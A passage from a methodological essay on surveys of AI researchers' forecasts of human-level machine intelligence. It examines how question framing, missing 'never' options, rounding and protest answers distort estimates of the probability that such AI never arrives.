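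Kruel eventually changed the milestone for his experts to AI roughly as good as humans "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reproduces the final questions and the accompanying email, and neither offers "never" as an answer. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), Kruel interviewed 37 experts, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

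The summary includes no count of "never" answers. If a "full" answer means three years, which seems likely, then the medians exclude anyone who correctly replied that there was no year for 90%. The median of 2070 would then describe only people who were at least 90% confident that such AI would eventually arrive. The other 17 experts can't simply be counted as sceptics, since AI Impacts notes that seven of them gave enough detail for a separate dataset of predictions, and people also had other reasons for not giving numbers.

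Pat Hayes, a long-established AI researcher and one of Kruel's experts, replied that he would say "never" if "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human being, which he thought close to impossible and not useful. He rejected the idea that intelligence has levels and pointed out that machines were already better than people at some things. Counting him as a "never" for HLMI would be wrong, though a form with boxes would not have let him make that distinction.

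### Thirty ticks for "no method"

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire allows a more direct test of coherence. Before asking about dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI, partly to get people thinking about what it would involve. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and 17.8% (30 of 169) ticked the last one, "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

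Read literally, this answer means that nobody will ever develop HLMI, because no method will ever contribute to it. Someone who believes that should click "never" in all three boxes, but only 2 respondents clicked it at 10%. If there were no blanks, at least 28 of the 30 named a year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, and at least 23 named a year for a 50% chance.

At least at the 10% level, respondents can't have expressed disbelief by giving absurdly late dates. The standard deviation of their answers was 59 years, and a single answer of 5000, the latest year offered, would have raised it above 200.

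The average probability of never depends heavily on which answer we believe. If all 30 really thought HLMI impossible, they alone would bring the average to nearly 18%, almost the top of the range calculated above, even if everyone else gave never a probability of zero.

The most likely explanation is that many of them read the option as "no *single* method". The question asked what would contribute "the most", and respondents ticked between four and five options on average, so many evidently thought HLMI would take a combination of approaches. Someone with that view could tick "no method" to express it.

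Two of Müller and Bostrom's findings fit this reading. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. They also found that the four groups chose similar approaches, with no significant differences except on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which was ticked by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors. If "no method" had meant "impossible", people at conferences devoted to building AGI should have ticked it much less often than the philosophers. Neither finding is decisive, because 30 ticks are too few to reveal a modest difference between groups, and a correlation with dates would leave out anyone who clicked "never".

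Some sceptics may also have treated the question about dates as a hypothetical. The whole questionnaire was on one web page, and in the next two questions, about superintelligence and its effects, respondents were told to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". A respondent who had read ahead might have applied this assumption to the question about dates and answered "if it happens, then by 2050". In that case, the three counts of "never" and the limits on the average are too low.

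The ticks may instead have come from people with strong but not total doubts, who chose "no method" as the closest option to a sceptical one and then clicked "never" at 90%. The similar totals, 30 and 28, don't show that mostly the same people gave both answers, because the totals could be the same even if nobody gave both.

A clerical error is also possible. The list of approaches contains at least one, because the 2.6% for Bayesian nets does not match a whole number of people out of 169 (four would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%). All the other percentages in the list do match, and there is no particular reason to suspect the figure for "no method".

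Individual answers could settle most of this, and Müller and Bostrom said they would put the anonymised raw data on a companion website. It would be most useful to look up what else the 30 ticked. If most of them also chose approaches such as neural networks or cognitive science, they can hardly have meant that nothing would ever contribute. If they ticked nothing else and still gave ordinary dates, the hypothetical reading is much more plausible, and analysts should put less trust in the low counts of "never".

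It would also help to know how many of the 28 people who clicked "never" at 90% also answered "no method". If the two answers were unrelated, about five people should have given both, so an overlap of twenty would show that people mostly answered "no method" to express doubt. The same file would show whether anyone clicked "never" at 10% and then named a year for 90%, which would be incoherent.

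## Asking for probabilities by year or for years by probability

Müller and Bostrom gave everybody the same form, so their results can't show how much the form affected the answers. ESPAI assigns different forms to respondents at random, so its results can be used to measure that effect. It collected 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran a fourth round in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote around October 2025, when the 2023 paper came out in a journal, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

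For every question about timing, half the respondents get fixed years and half get fixed probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the HLMI question fixes either 10, 20 and 40 years or probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Questions about jobs and narrower tasks use 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 in the HLMI question was a mistake in the first survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that later rounds would be comparable. (The 2016 paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which doesn't match the questionnaire.)

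Respondents are assigned a framing at random, so the two halves should hold much the same beliefs. If people answered consistently, both sets of answers would lie on the same curve, so any large gap between them must come from the framing. Each respondent keeps one framing for the whole survey to limit confusion, but this means nobody answers the same question both ways. The data can therefore show that the two halves disagree, but not that any one person is inconsistent.

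### What a doubter can write on each form

In the fixed-years version of the 2023 survey, someone certain that HLMI will arrive in 2070 and someone certain that it never will would both write 0% for all three years, because the last year on the form is 2063. Respondents can't express stronger doubt than that, so these answers don't show whether they expect HLMI after 2063 or never.

With fixed probabilities, the same two people could give completely different answers. The first would write "47" three times, and the second could write "never" three times. But the form doesn't list "never" as an answer, and asking how many years until a 90% probability suggests that such a number exists.

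Hardly anyone typed "never". AI Impacts replaced each "never" with 100 million years before calculating anything, so a few such answers dominate an average. Adamczewski lists an average of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI among the 875 people who answered in this framing. Four answers of "never" would produce almost exactly that figure. The average for a 50% chance was 1,310 years. A single "never" would have pushed it above 100,000, so nobody can have given that answer. By the same arithmetic, about four of the nearly 400 people asked about FAOL typed "never" at 90%, three at 50% and two at 10%.

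Four out of 875 is less than half a percent, compared with the 16.5% who clicked "never" at 90% on Müller and Bostrom's form. ESPAI's milestone is harder to reach, which should have raised the share. The surveys are eleven years apart and reached different people, so the missing "never" box can't explain the whole difference, but it may well explain some of it.

Some doubters may have left a blank instead. In 2023, people most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about how many years it would take until AI researchers could be fully automated. Almost 10% of those who saw it gave no answer, compared with about 4% for the average question. Grace and colleagues also dropped 568 of the 17,793 answers across all milestones because they were incomplete. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that a milestone will never be reached could reasonably fill in the years for 10% and 50% and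 leave 90% blank, and the cleaning rules would then remove her answer. Nobody has reported how many of the 568 fit this pattern, and some came from the other framing.

### The size of the gap

The table gives the median answers to both forms. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Milestone and survey | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years |
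|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (40 years) |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL, 2016 | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% (50 years) |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (50 years) |

In 2016, the median respondent asked for years at fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. The median respondent asked for probabilities at fixed years put the chance within 40 years at 30%. In 2023, the answers reached 50% after 20 years with fixed probabilities and after 40 with fixed years. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers show the same ratio, reaching 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 with fixed years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

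The usual comparison makes the FAOL answers from 2023 look even more contradictory, but it overstates a real disagreement. It pairs the fixed-probabilities half's median of 70 years for a 50% chance with the fixed-years half's median of a 10% chance within 50 years. One person could hold both views if they expected the probability to stay low for half a century and then climb steeply. A fairer comparison uses the same chance or the same date. The fixed-probabilities half reached 10% after 40 years and the fixed-years half after 50. At 50 years, a straight line between the fixed-probabilities half's answers gives about 23%, compared with the fixed-years half's 10%.

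The choice of form matters more for the probability of never than any of these dates, because the same population's answers can allow a high probability under one form and only a low one under the other. In 2023, at least half of the people given fixed years left 90% or more of their probability for FAOL unassigned, so their probability of never could be that high. At least half of the people given fixed probabilities named a date within 100 years by which they were 90% sure of FAOL, which limits their probability of never to 10%.

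Judging by the other half's answers, the unassigned probability mostly concerns late dates. At least 15% of the fixed-years half gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities half, at least 15% thought it would take 100 years or more to reach even a 10% chance, and only about 1% typed "never" anywhere. Most of the people who wrote 0% would presumably have named a distant date on the other form. Whether they would have believed that date is harder to say, since the form pushed them to give one.

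The same applies to an easier milestone, retail sales. In 2023, the median respondent asked for probabilities by fixed years gave a 90% chance that retail salespeople would be fully automatable within 50 years. Among respondents asked for years by fixed probabilities, more than 85% put the 90% date less than 50 years away. It would be odd to read the remaining 10% in the first answer as a typical AI researcher's probability that the job can never be automated.

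### The forms differ most near the top of the curve

AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that asking about fixed years "universally" produces later forecasts for HLMI and the jobs. The results are less uniform for the 32 narrower tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Levermore (2023), who scored some of the forecasts, compared ten tasks and found that fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. He counted transcribing speech among the five, but it belongs with the two, because respondents given fixed years put its chance within 10 years at 65%, while those given fixed probabilities put it at 50%.

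A fuller check uses all the published medians from 2016. In 45 cases, the median year given by the respondents who were asked about fixed probabilities was also one of the fixed years put to the other half, so the two groups' probabilities for that year can be compared directly.

| Chance the fixed-probabilities half attached to the date | Cases | Fixed-years half gave less | The same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
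| 10% | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |

The cases aren't independent, because some milestones appear more than once, and some tasks had only a couple of dozen respondents. Still, the pattern at 90% is clear. People given fixed probabilities put a 90% chance on AI being able to handle telephone banking within 10 years, while people given fixed years put it at 40%. Answers also differed for folding laundry (90% against 55%) and for answering factual questions with a web search (90% against 50%).

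These are the answers an analyst would use to estimate a probability of never, since they show how close the curve gets to 100%. The telephone banking figures show how wrong such an estimate can be. Respondents who were given fixed years left 60% of the probability unassigned after 10 years but only 1% after 50, so they thought it would probably take more than 10 years but had almost no doubt that it would happen.

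The gap is also larger for more distant milestones. Both halves gave truck drivers' work a 50% chance of being fully automated within 10 years. For surgeons, one half reached 50% at 30 years and the other at 50 years. For AI researchers, one half reached 50% at 50 years, while the other gave only a 10% chance by then. AGI is at the distant end of this range, where the framing matters most.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

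ESPAI shows a second large framing effect, based on which of its two broad milestones respondents are asked about. In all three published surveys, the forecast year for a 50% chance of FAOL was more than 60 years later than for HLMI. In 2016, respondents asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues think the dates for FAOL and HLMI should be close because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts went further in 2016, writing that FAOL must logically come before HLMI. Respondents got the order wrong even for a single job, since their median date for a 50% chance of automating AI researchers was 50 years away, ten years later than their date for machines that could do everything.

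Fear of war or collapse could lead respondents to forecast FAOL later, or never, without affecting their HLMI forecasts, since only the HLMI question rules out major disruption. However, the two forecasts don't fit this explanation well. Adamczewski's reconstruction has HLMI reaching 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and FAOL reaching 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. If permanent disruption explained the difference, it would have to remove about 30 of the 50 percentage points that HLMI gains by mid-century, but none of the 30 it gains over the next sixty years, since FAOL gains 30 points in that period too. Later arrivals should be more exposed to disaster, since there is more time for one to happen. A disruption that only delayed progress would fit better, but respondents would have to consider it more likely than not.

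In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also read "full automation" as meaning that employers actually adopt the machines, although the definition tells them to consider only feasibility. The physical-work explanation fits poorly with other answers in the survey. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents in 2023 most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). If physical work were the reason they expected FAOL to take longer, plumbers and nurses should have been named more often than programmers.

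Question order seems a more likely explanation. People asked about HLMI get the question straight away, while those asked about FAOL first estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then do the same for a job they think would be among the last to go, and only then give a date for all jobs. By that point they have a difficult case in mind. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for the job they had picked and 90 years away for all jobs. (Some of them must have been inconsistent, because all jobs can't be automated before one of them is.) The two figures are close enough to suggest that many people reused the date for their hardest case.

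If so, the FAOL answers may be the more thoughtful ones. A single exception rules out both "every task" and "every occupation", but only the FAOL respondents had to look for one. But concentrating on the hardest job they can imagine may make it seem harder to automate than it is. The survey could separate the effect of question order from that of wording by asking some people about FAOL before the individual jobs.

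Whatever the cause, readers mostly see the HLMI figure, which reflects less doubt than the FAOL one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint about the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Why fixed years might produce more doubt

The difference between fixed years and fixed probabilities doesn't depend on expertise in AI. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also gave later forecasts when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The page says AI Impacts had not seen the bias elsewhere, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites two papers from the forecasting literature (Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore, 2013; Wallsten and others, 2016) that had already documented differences between the two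 methods. It says this research gives no clear guidance on which method is more accurate.

Another possible explanation is **anchoring**, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. They don't simply copy a number from the form, since the median answers for "10 years" in 2016 ranged from 0% for FAOL to 90% for beating people at Angry Birds. But they could be anchoring on their own first answer. People who first give a low probability for 10 years may not raise it enough for 20 and 50, which would make the curve too flat, while people who first name a near year for 10% may not go far enough ahead for 50% and 90%, which would make it too steep. Both errors would widen the gap between the curves towards the top, where it is in fact widest. Anchoring on the first answer can't be the full explanation, because the first answers already differ. In 2023, people asked when there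 would be a 10% chance of HLMI said in 5 years, but people asked for the probability in 10 years also said 10%.

The partition dependence described earlier has a similar problem. A question about whether HLMI will exist by a given year has two possible outcomes, which could pull answers towards 50%. That would make high probabilities too low, as they seem to be, but it would also make low probabilities too high. In the six cases from 2016 where one half of respondents gave a date a 10% chance, the other half gave a lower probability five times. Overprecision, the tendency to give too narrow a range, has the same problem. It would make people's 90% dates too early and their 10% dates too late, but the 10% dates are also early compared with the other half's answers.

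**Rounding to 0%.** A respondent who thinks FAOL has a 0.3% chance within 20 years will probably write 0. Grace says in the *FAQ* that many answers of 0% and 1% to ESPAI's questions on human extinction might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. Rounding matters a lot when counting people who seem certain, because someone who writes 0% may not mean zero. But it changes an answer by a percentage point or two at most, so it can't account for the difference between 50% and 30% for HLMI, or between 90% and 40% for telephone banking. Not everyone rounded, since the median for FAOL in 2016 was 0.01%.

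People may be reluctant to name far-off years because "300 years" feels sillier to write than "5%". If so, people given fixed probabilities would name earlier dates, especially for remote milestones. This fits the sequence from truck drivers to AI researchers very well, and would also explain why so few people typed "never". But many people did write large numbers. The median date for a 90% chance of FAOL was 200 years away in 2016, and at least 15% of respondents in 2023 said 500 years or more. Reluctance also can't explain a difference between 5 and 10 years for HLMI, since neither date is remote.

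Treating 90% as "sure" doesn't explain why these dates were early compared with the other half's answers, because people who wait until they feel sure should name dates that are too late. A looser reading of 90% fits better. The questions about jobs and tasks describe 90% as a "high chance", and someone who would call 70% a high chance might give her 70% date. That would help to explain the results for laundry and telephone banking, but not for HLMI, because the 2016 question had no such labels and still produced a gap at 50%, which is difficult to misread.

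Another possibility, suggested by the data-cleaning rules, is that some people read the years as separate periods, taking "in 20 years" to mean "between 10 and 20 years from now". In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. They removed another 117 answers, from 67 people, because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. (Another passage in the same appendix gives lower counts.) Someone who misread the years this way and answered 10%, 30% and 60% would have had those answers removed only if she had given falling probabilities on another question. Otherwise, her answers would make the curve too low at the last year, where she really meant 100%. This could explain part of the gap, but most people can't have made the mistake, because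 the medians for many of the 2016 tasks add up to well over 200%.

None of these explanations accounts for everything. Most likely, respondents adjust their answers poorly from one box to the next, which would widen the gap between the halves near the top of the curve, and are also reluctant to name distant dates for remote milestones. Varying the form could help test this. For instance, if respondents had to start with 50 years and work backwards, anchoring on the first answer should affect the results differently, while reluctance to name distant dates should stay the same.

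The 2016 data also suggest that the framing effect was modest compared with regional differences. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* implies that asking for years at fixed probabilities shortened an individual's estimate of the time until even odds of HLMI by about 29%. Having studied in North America instead of Asia was associated with an estimate almost three times as long. In 2023 the fitted curves for the two framings differed by a factor of two, but that figure compares aggregate curves instead of individual estimates, so the framing effect may not have grown.

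### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

If one framing produced more accurate forecasts, analysts could rely on it and discount the other. Levermore made a start by checking the 32 narrow tasks from 2016 against what AI could do in February 2023. He judged that AI could do 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each event's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts' median forecasts got 0.21. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and making every forecast 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29.

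The experts were about right on the overall pace, but their score of 0.21 is weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, but not which ones, could get the same score by giving each a 31% chance. Levermore did find a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, though he shuffled them only once. His method also rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability on the form, which he thinks counts against the experts.

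More importantly, he scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because no fixed year had yet arrived. His "1.5 times later" version of those answers is a poor substitute for the fixed-years answers, which for these tasks are about the same at 50% but much lower at 90%. Its score therefore doesn't show that fixed-years answers do worse.

The 10-year answers were for mid-2026, so both framings can now be scored for that date. Adding up the fixed-years medians gives a predicted total of about 13 of the 32 tasks by then, while drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 18. The fixed-years framing gives at least even odds for 16 tasks, compared with 28 for the fixed-probabilities framing.

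The 10 tasks that Levermore had already counted as done don't show which form is more accurate. The fixed-probabilities half had given six of them a higher 10-year chance than the fixed-years half did, one a lower chance and three the same chance. But a completed task always favours the form that gave it the higher probability, so a fair test must also include tasks that weren't done in time. For example, if robots still couldn't fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities forecast of 90% would get a penalty of 0.81 on that task, against 0.30 for the fixed-years forecast of 55%.

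AI has since done some of the tasks that Levermore marked as not yet done. It can now write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, which favours fixed probabilities (about 65% within 10 years, against 25% with fixed years). It can also match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, but that is almost no evidence for either framing, because both halves of the respondents were badly wrong. The half given fixed years put the chance at 5% within 10 years, and the half given fixed probabilities didn't expect even a 10% chance for 15 years.

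Neither framing has yet proved more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which is better, and they weight the two equally in their combined forecasts. Scoring the forecasts for all 32 tasks would be useful, but it would mostly test how well people judge the next ten years. Levermore doubts that accuracy on near-term tasks is good evidence of accuracy on distant ones, and no result from 2026 can show which framing better estimates the chance that something will never happen.

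## When "never" is a protest, a rounded doubt or "I don't know"

Events can't show whether someone who answered "never" was right, but a pollster can still find out what she meant. She may have thought it through and be almost certain that AGI won't arrive, in which case her probability of never is near 100%. She may give AGI a small chance and have rounded it down to zero, which makes her probability of never somewhat lower. She may have no idea and dislike guessing, so her answer gives no information about her probability. Or she may object to the question because of its definition of AGI, who is asking or the hype around the subject, and her probability could be almost anything.

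### What respondents wrote in the comment box

Some people who took Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey left comments, published as *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the website of PT-AI, the philosophy conference that supplied one of the four groups. One anonymous comment comes close to a considered "never". After listing human abilities such as scrambling eggs, telling jokes and proving theorems, the writer found it "hard to imagine" that machines would reach all human capability. But the survey asked only about *most professions*, so the comment doesn't settle which answer the writer should have given. C. D. Spyropoulos doubted that digital machines could combine the abilities that different professions need but thought that biological computers might do better, which amounts to "never" only if a biological computer doesn't count as a machine.

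J. Mark Bishop objected to the definition because Müller and Bostrom hadn't specified what a "profession" is, and because someone could expect machines to match people in several separate professions without accepting that they could do so in most professions at once. He wrote that this forces the answers "never" on dates and "zero" on the later question about superintelligence. But he also said that he couldn't seriously imagine a machine having the overall understanding that such generality would require. His "never" is both an objection to the question and a belief about machines, so an analyst who classified it as only one would miss the other.

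Another respondent noticed the same vagueness but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. This person wrote that if a system built for a single profession counts, HLMI might already have been reached, depending on what "most" means and how finely one divides human work.

Other commenters had no forecast to give. Mate Toth called the subject unpredictable and the questions "kind of meaningless", then added, "of course I don't know". Rolf Pfeifer found it extremely hard to offer anything beyond "mere guessing", and he too was unsure what "most human professions" meant. PT-AI doesn't print their dates beside their comments, so they may have clicked "never" or entered a year they didn't believe in.

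Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. He wanted the question about research methods to include "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved" and the stronger "I am convinced that the aim will never be achieved". The only option of this kind was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which may be one reason far more people ticked it than clicked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI.

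A similar dispute arose in 2025 over a LEAP question about the state of AI at the end of 2030. Panelists had to predict how many of their colleagues would then choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious (AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours) and that nobody could choose "none of these". Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that "slow" would still be the "best matching" choice if progress were slower than that, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. A prediction that many colleagues will choose "slow" could therefore come from someone who expects AI to stall or someone who thinks it has already reached that scenario.

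### How Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid resistance

Müller and Bostrom had expected objections and worded their questionnaire to prevent them. They defined HLMI by what it can do and avoided "singularity", "artificial general intelligence", "cognitive system" and even "artificial intelligence", because existing terms would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They also kept the questionnaire short and its choices simple.

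Alexander Kruel's interviews from the same period show the problem they wanted to avoid. Kruel asked when there would be "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, replied that human-level intelligence is "a largely meaningless phrase" and gave no dates. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought the question lumped too many abilities together, so he asked instead when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He answered 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three probabilities. Someone with Bentley's objection might have ticked "never" on a form with boxes, and the same form would not have recorded Nilsson's objection at all.

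The new term helped less than its inventors hoped, since Bishop and Pfeifer raised much the same objection about "professions" instead. The invitation may also have reduced the benefit of the careful wording. It carried both inventors' names and said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so anyone who disliked that subject knew how the answers would be used. But the expert who said he or she couldn't tell what a "typical human" is eventually agreed to answer, so pollsters can overcome some objections by following up.

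### Protest zeros

Economists have long had the same trouble with surveys that ask what people would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner water in a lake. A respondent who writes $0 may not care about the lake, or she may care a great deal but think that the polluter should pay or that the government would waste the money. Economists call the second kind of answer a protest zero. To identify protests, they usually ask everyone who writes zero for a reason. "It's worth nothing to me" and "I can't afford it" normally count as true zeros, while "the polluter should pay" counts as a protest. Many analysts drop the protests before they calculate an average.

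Dropping protest answers can change the result a lot. Suppose 60 out of 100 households offer $20 each and 40 offer nothing, for an average of $12. If 25 of the 40 zeros are protests, removing them raises the average to $16.

A protest "never" is like a protest zero in that asking for a reason could expose it, and dropping it moves the average in a predictable direction. Protest zeros pull the average value of the lake down because a true value can't be below zero. Reading every "never" as near-certainty overstates the average probability of never if some are protests, because that probability can't be above 100%.

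The comparison fails when an analyst has to decide whether to drop the answer. The analyst can learn little about how much someone values a lake from her view of who should pay for it. But an objection to the concept of AGI is often part of the reason for doubting that AGI will arrive, as it was for Bishop. An economist can also change the method of payment to remove an objection and still be asking about the same lake. If a pollster changes the definition of AGI to satisfy a critic, the critic's new answer is a forecast of a different event, as Nilsson's was.

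### "50%" as "I don't know"

Psychologists have found that people sometimes give a number as a probability when they mean "I don't know". When surveys asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answered 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the answer format. With an open-ended scale, some respondents seem to have used "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying that one has no idea. The excess of 50s disappeared when the scale had explicit response options.

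In a later study, *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each number was "a good estimate" or whether they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than people who had given other numbers. The numbers given by people who said they didn't know were also less informative, because they were less closely related to the respondent's age, illnesses and visits to specialists. People with less education and weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for this.

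The study matters for AGI surveys because people who have no idea may write 50% when asked for the probability of AGI by a fixed year. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer for HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%. If some respondents wrote 50% to mean "I don't know", their other 50% isn't a forecast that HLMI will arrive later or never. It's unclear how common this is among AI researchers, who should be more comfortable with numbers than the general public. A median also often falls on a round number anyway.

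When a survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years, respondents can't write "50%" to show that they don't know. Someone who didn't want to guess may have clicked Müller and Bostrom's "never" box instead. But "never" sounds like a firm opinion, whereas "fifty-fifty" is an ordinary way to express ignorance, so a person with no idea might be reluctant to choose "never". I don't know how often people used it this way, because no AGI survey so far has reported asking those who answered "never" whether they meant it as an estimate.

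The check on validity doesn't carry over either. Bruine de Bruin and Carman could compare answers about survival with facts that affect survival, but there is no equivalent for a person's forecast of AGI. The closest substitute might be to check whether the person's answer is stable over time. If someone says "never" this year and "2060" next year, with no change of reasoning, the first answer was probably not a considered belief.

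Some people may have a rough idea of the probability but no exact figure. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans how likely they were to develop dementia and let them answer with a range. Nearly half held imprecise probabilities. A person who thinks the probability that AGI will never be developed is "somewhere between 5% and 60%" can't say so on any of the AGI forms described above. A "don't know" option would record her as having no view, although she has ruled out near-certainty either way.

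### How far a 0% can be from zero

Most people round their probabilities, and some do so coarsely. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*, examined a long-running American survey that asks for chances from 0 to 100. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Giustinelli and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how coarsely they round, and replaced each number with the range of probabilities it could represent.

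Researchers could use the same method to reinterpret a 0% for AGI. If a respondent answers every similar question in multiples of 10, her 0% could mean anything up to 5%. If she elsewhere writes 1%, 2% and 4%, her 0% probably means less than 0.5%. The form can also force people to round. Müller and Bostrom's menu for the chance of superintelligence went up from 0% in steps of one percentage point, so a person who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

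Rounding distorts "never" less on a form that lists fixed probabilities and asks when AGI will reach each one. A person who gives AGI an 8% chance of ever arriving is right to answer "never" at 10%, because her estimate doesn't reach 10% at any date. On a list of dates, or on a question that asks for the chance of AGI "at any date", answering "never" or 0% would hide her 8%.

At the other end, someone who is 97% sure that AGI will arrive eventually may write 100%, which erases her 3% doubt. In surveys of people who mostly expect AGI, this rounding probably removes more doubt than sceptics add by rounding up to "never".

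### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found that an answer about a small probability can depend almost entirely on the format. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute had run a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction, and put similar questions to 912 college graduates for comparison. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

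The institute then went back to the same people, gave them some known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first estimate fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the second by a factor of 600,000.

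The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. 80,000 Hours quotes Karger as saying that when the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He isn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were trying to say that, they meant "as low as this form lets me go", and people who answer 0% on a percentage scale may mean the same.

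According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers sometimes think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. This mistake can't explain the fall, because someone who made it while trying to express a tiny risk in the "1 in X" format would enter a small X, which would raise the estimate.

Bouchard and Murphy disagree about how far the result applies to AGI surveys. Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold gap as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. Murphy, giving his own view, replied that this mistakes a problem in measuring very low probabilities for a general effect of framing. His objection is reasonable, because most experts' probabilities for AGI lie in the middle of the scale, where nobody has shown an effect close to this size. At the time of the interview, the institute also hadn't tried the experiment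 on experts or superforecasters.

But probabilities of never do often lie near 0% or 100%. A firm sceptic, for example, might put the chance that AGI will ever arrive at 2% on one form and 1 in a million on another. The difference would matter greatly to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI, but it would move her probability of never only from 98% to 99.9999%, which hardly affects an average.

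People who expect AGI could affect the average more, because there are so many of them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 142 people didn't click "never". If a follow-up had asked them for their probability of never as a percentage and they had all said 5%, they would have added about 4 points to the survey's average. If they had all said "1 in 100,000" after reading about lightning, they would have added almost nothing. The average probability of never was between about 4% and 18%, so the format of that one follow-up could have shifted it by a large fraction of its value.

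A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a post on an online forum, proposes a way to avoid choosing examples. The pollster first asks for a rough range, each one ten times lower than the last (1% to 10%, for example, or 0.1% to 1%), and then asks the respondent to narrow it down. The commenter suspects that people are much more likely to overstate a tiny probability than to understate it, because few of them ever think about events that rare. The ranges could still influence the answers, but they would show every respondent that a probability can be far below 1% without being zero.

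### Tests for a "never"

| What "never" may mean | Test | Result that would support this meaning |
|---|---|---|
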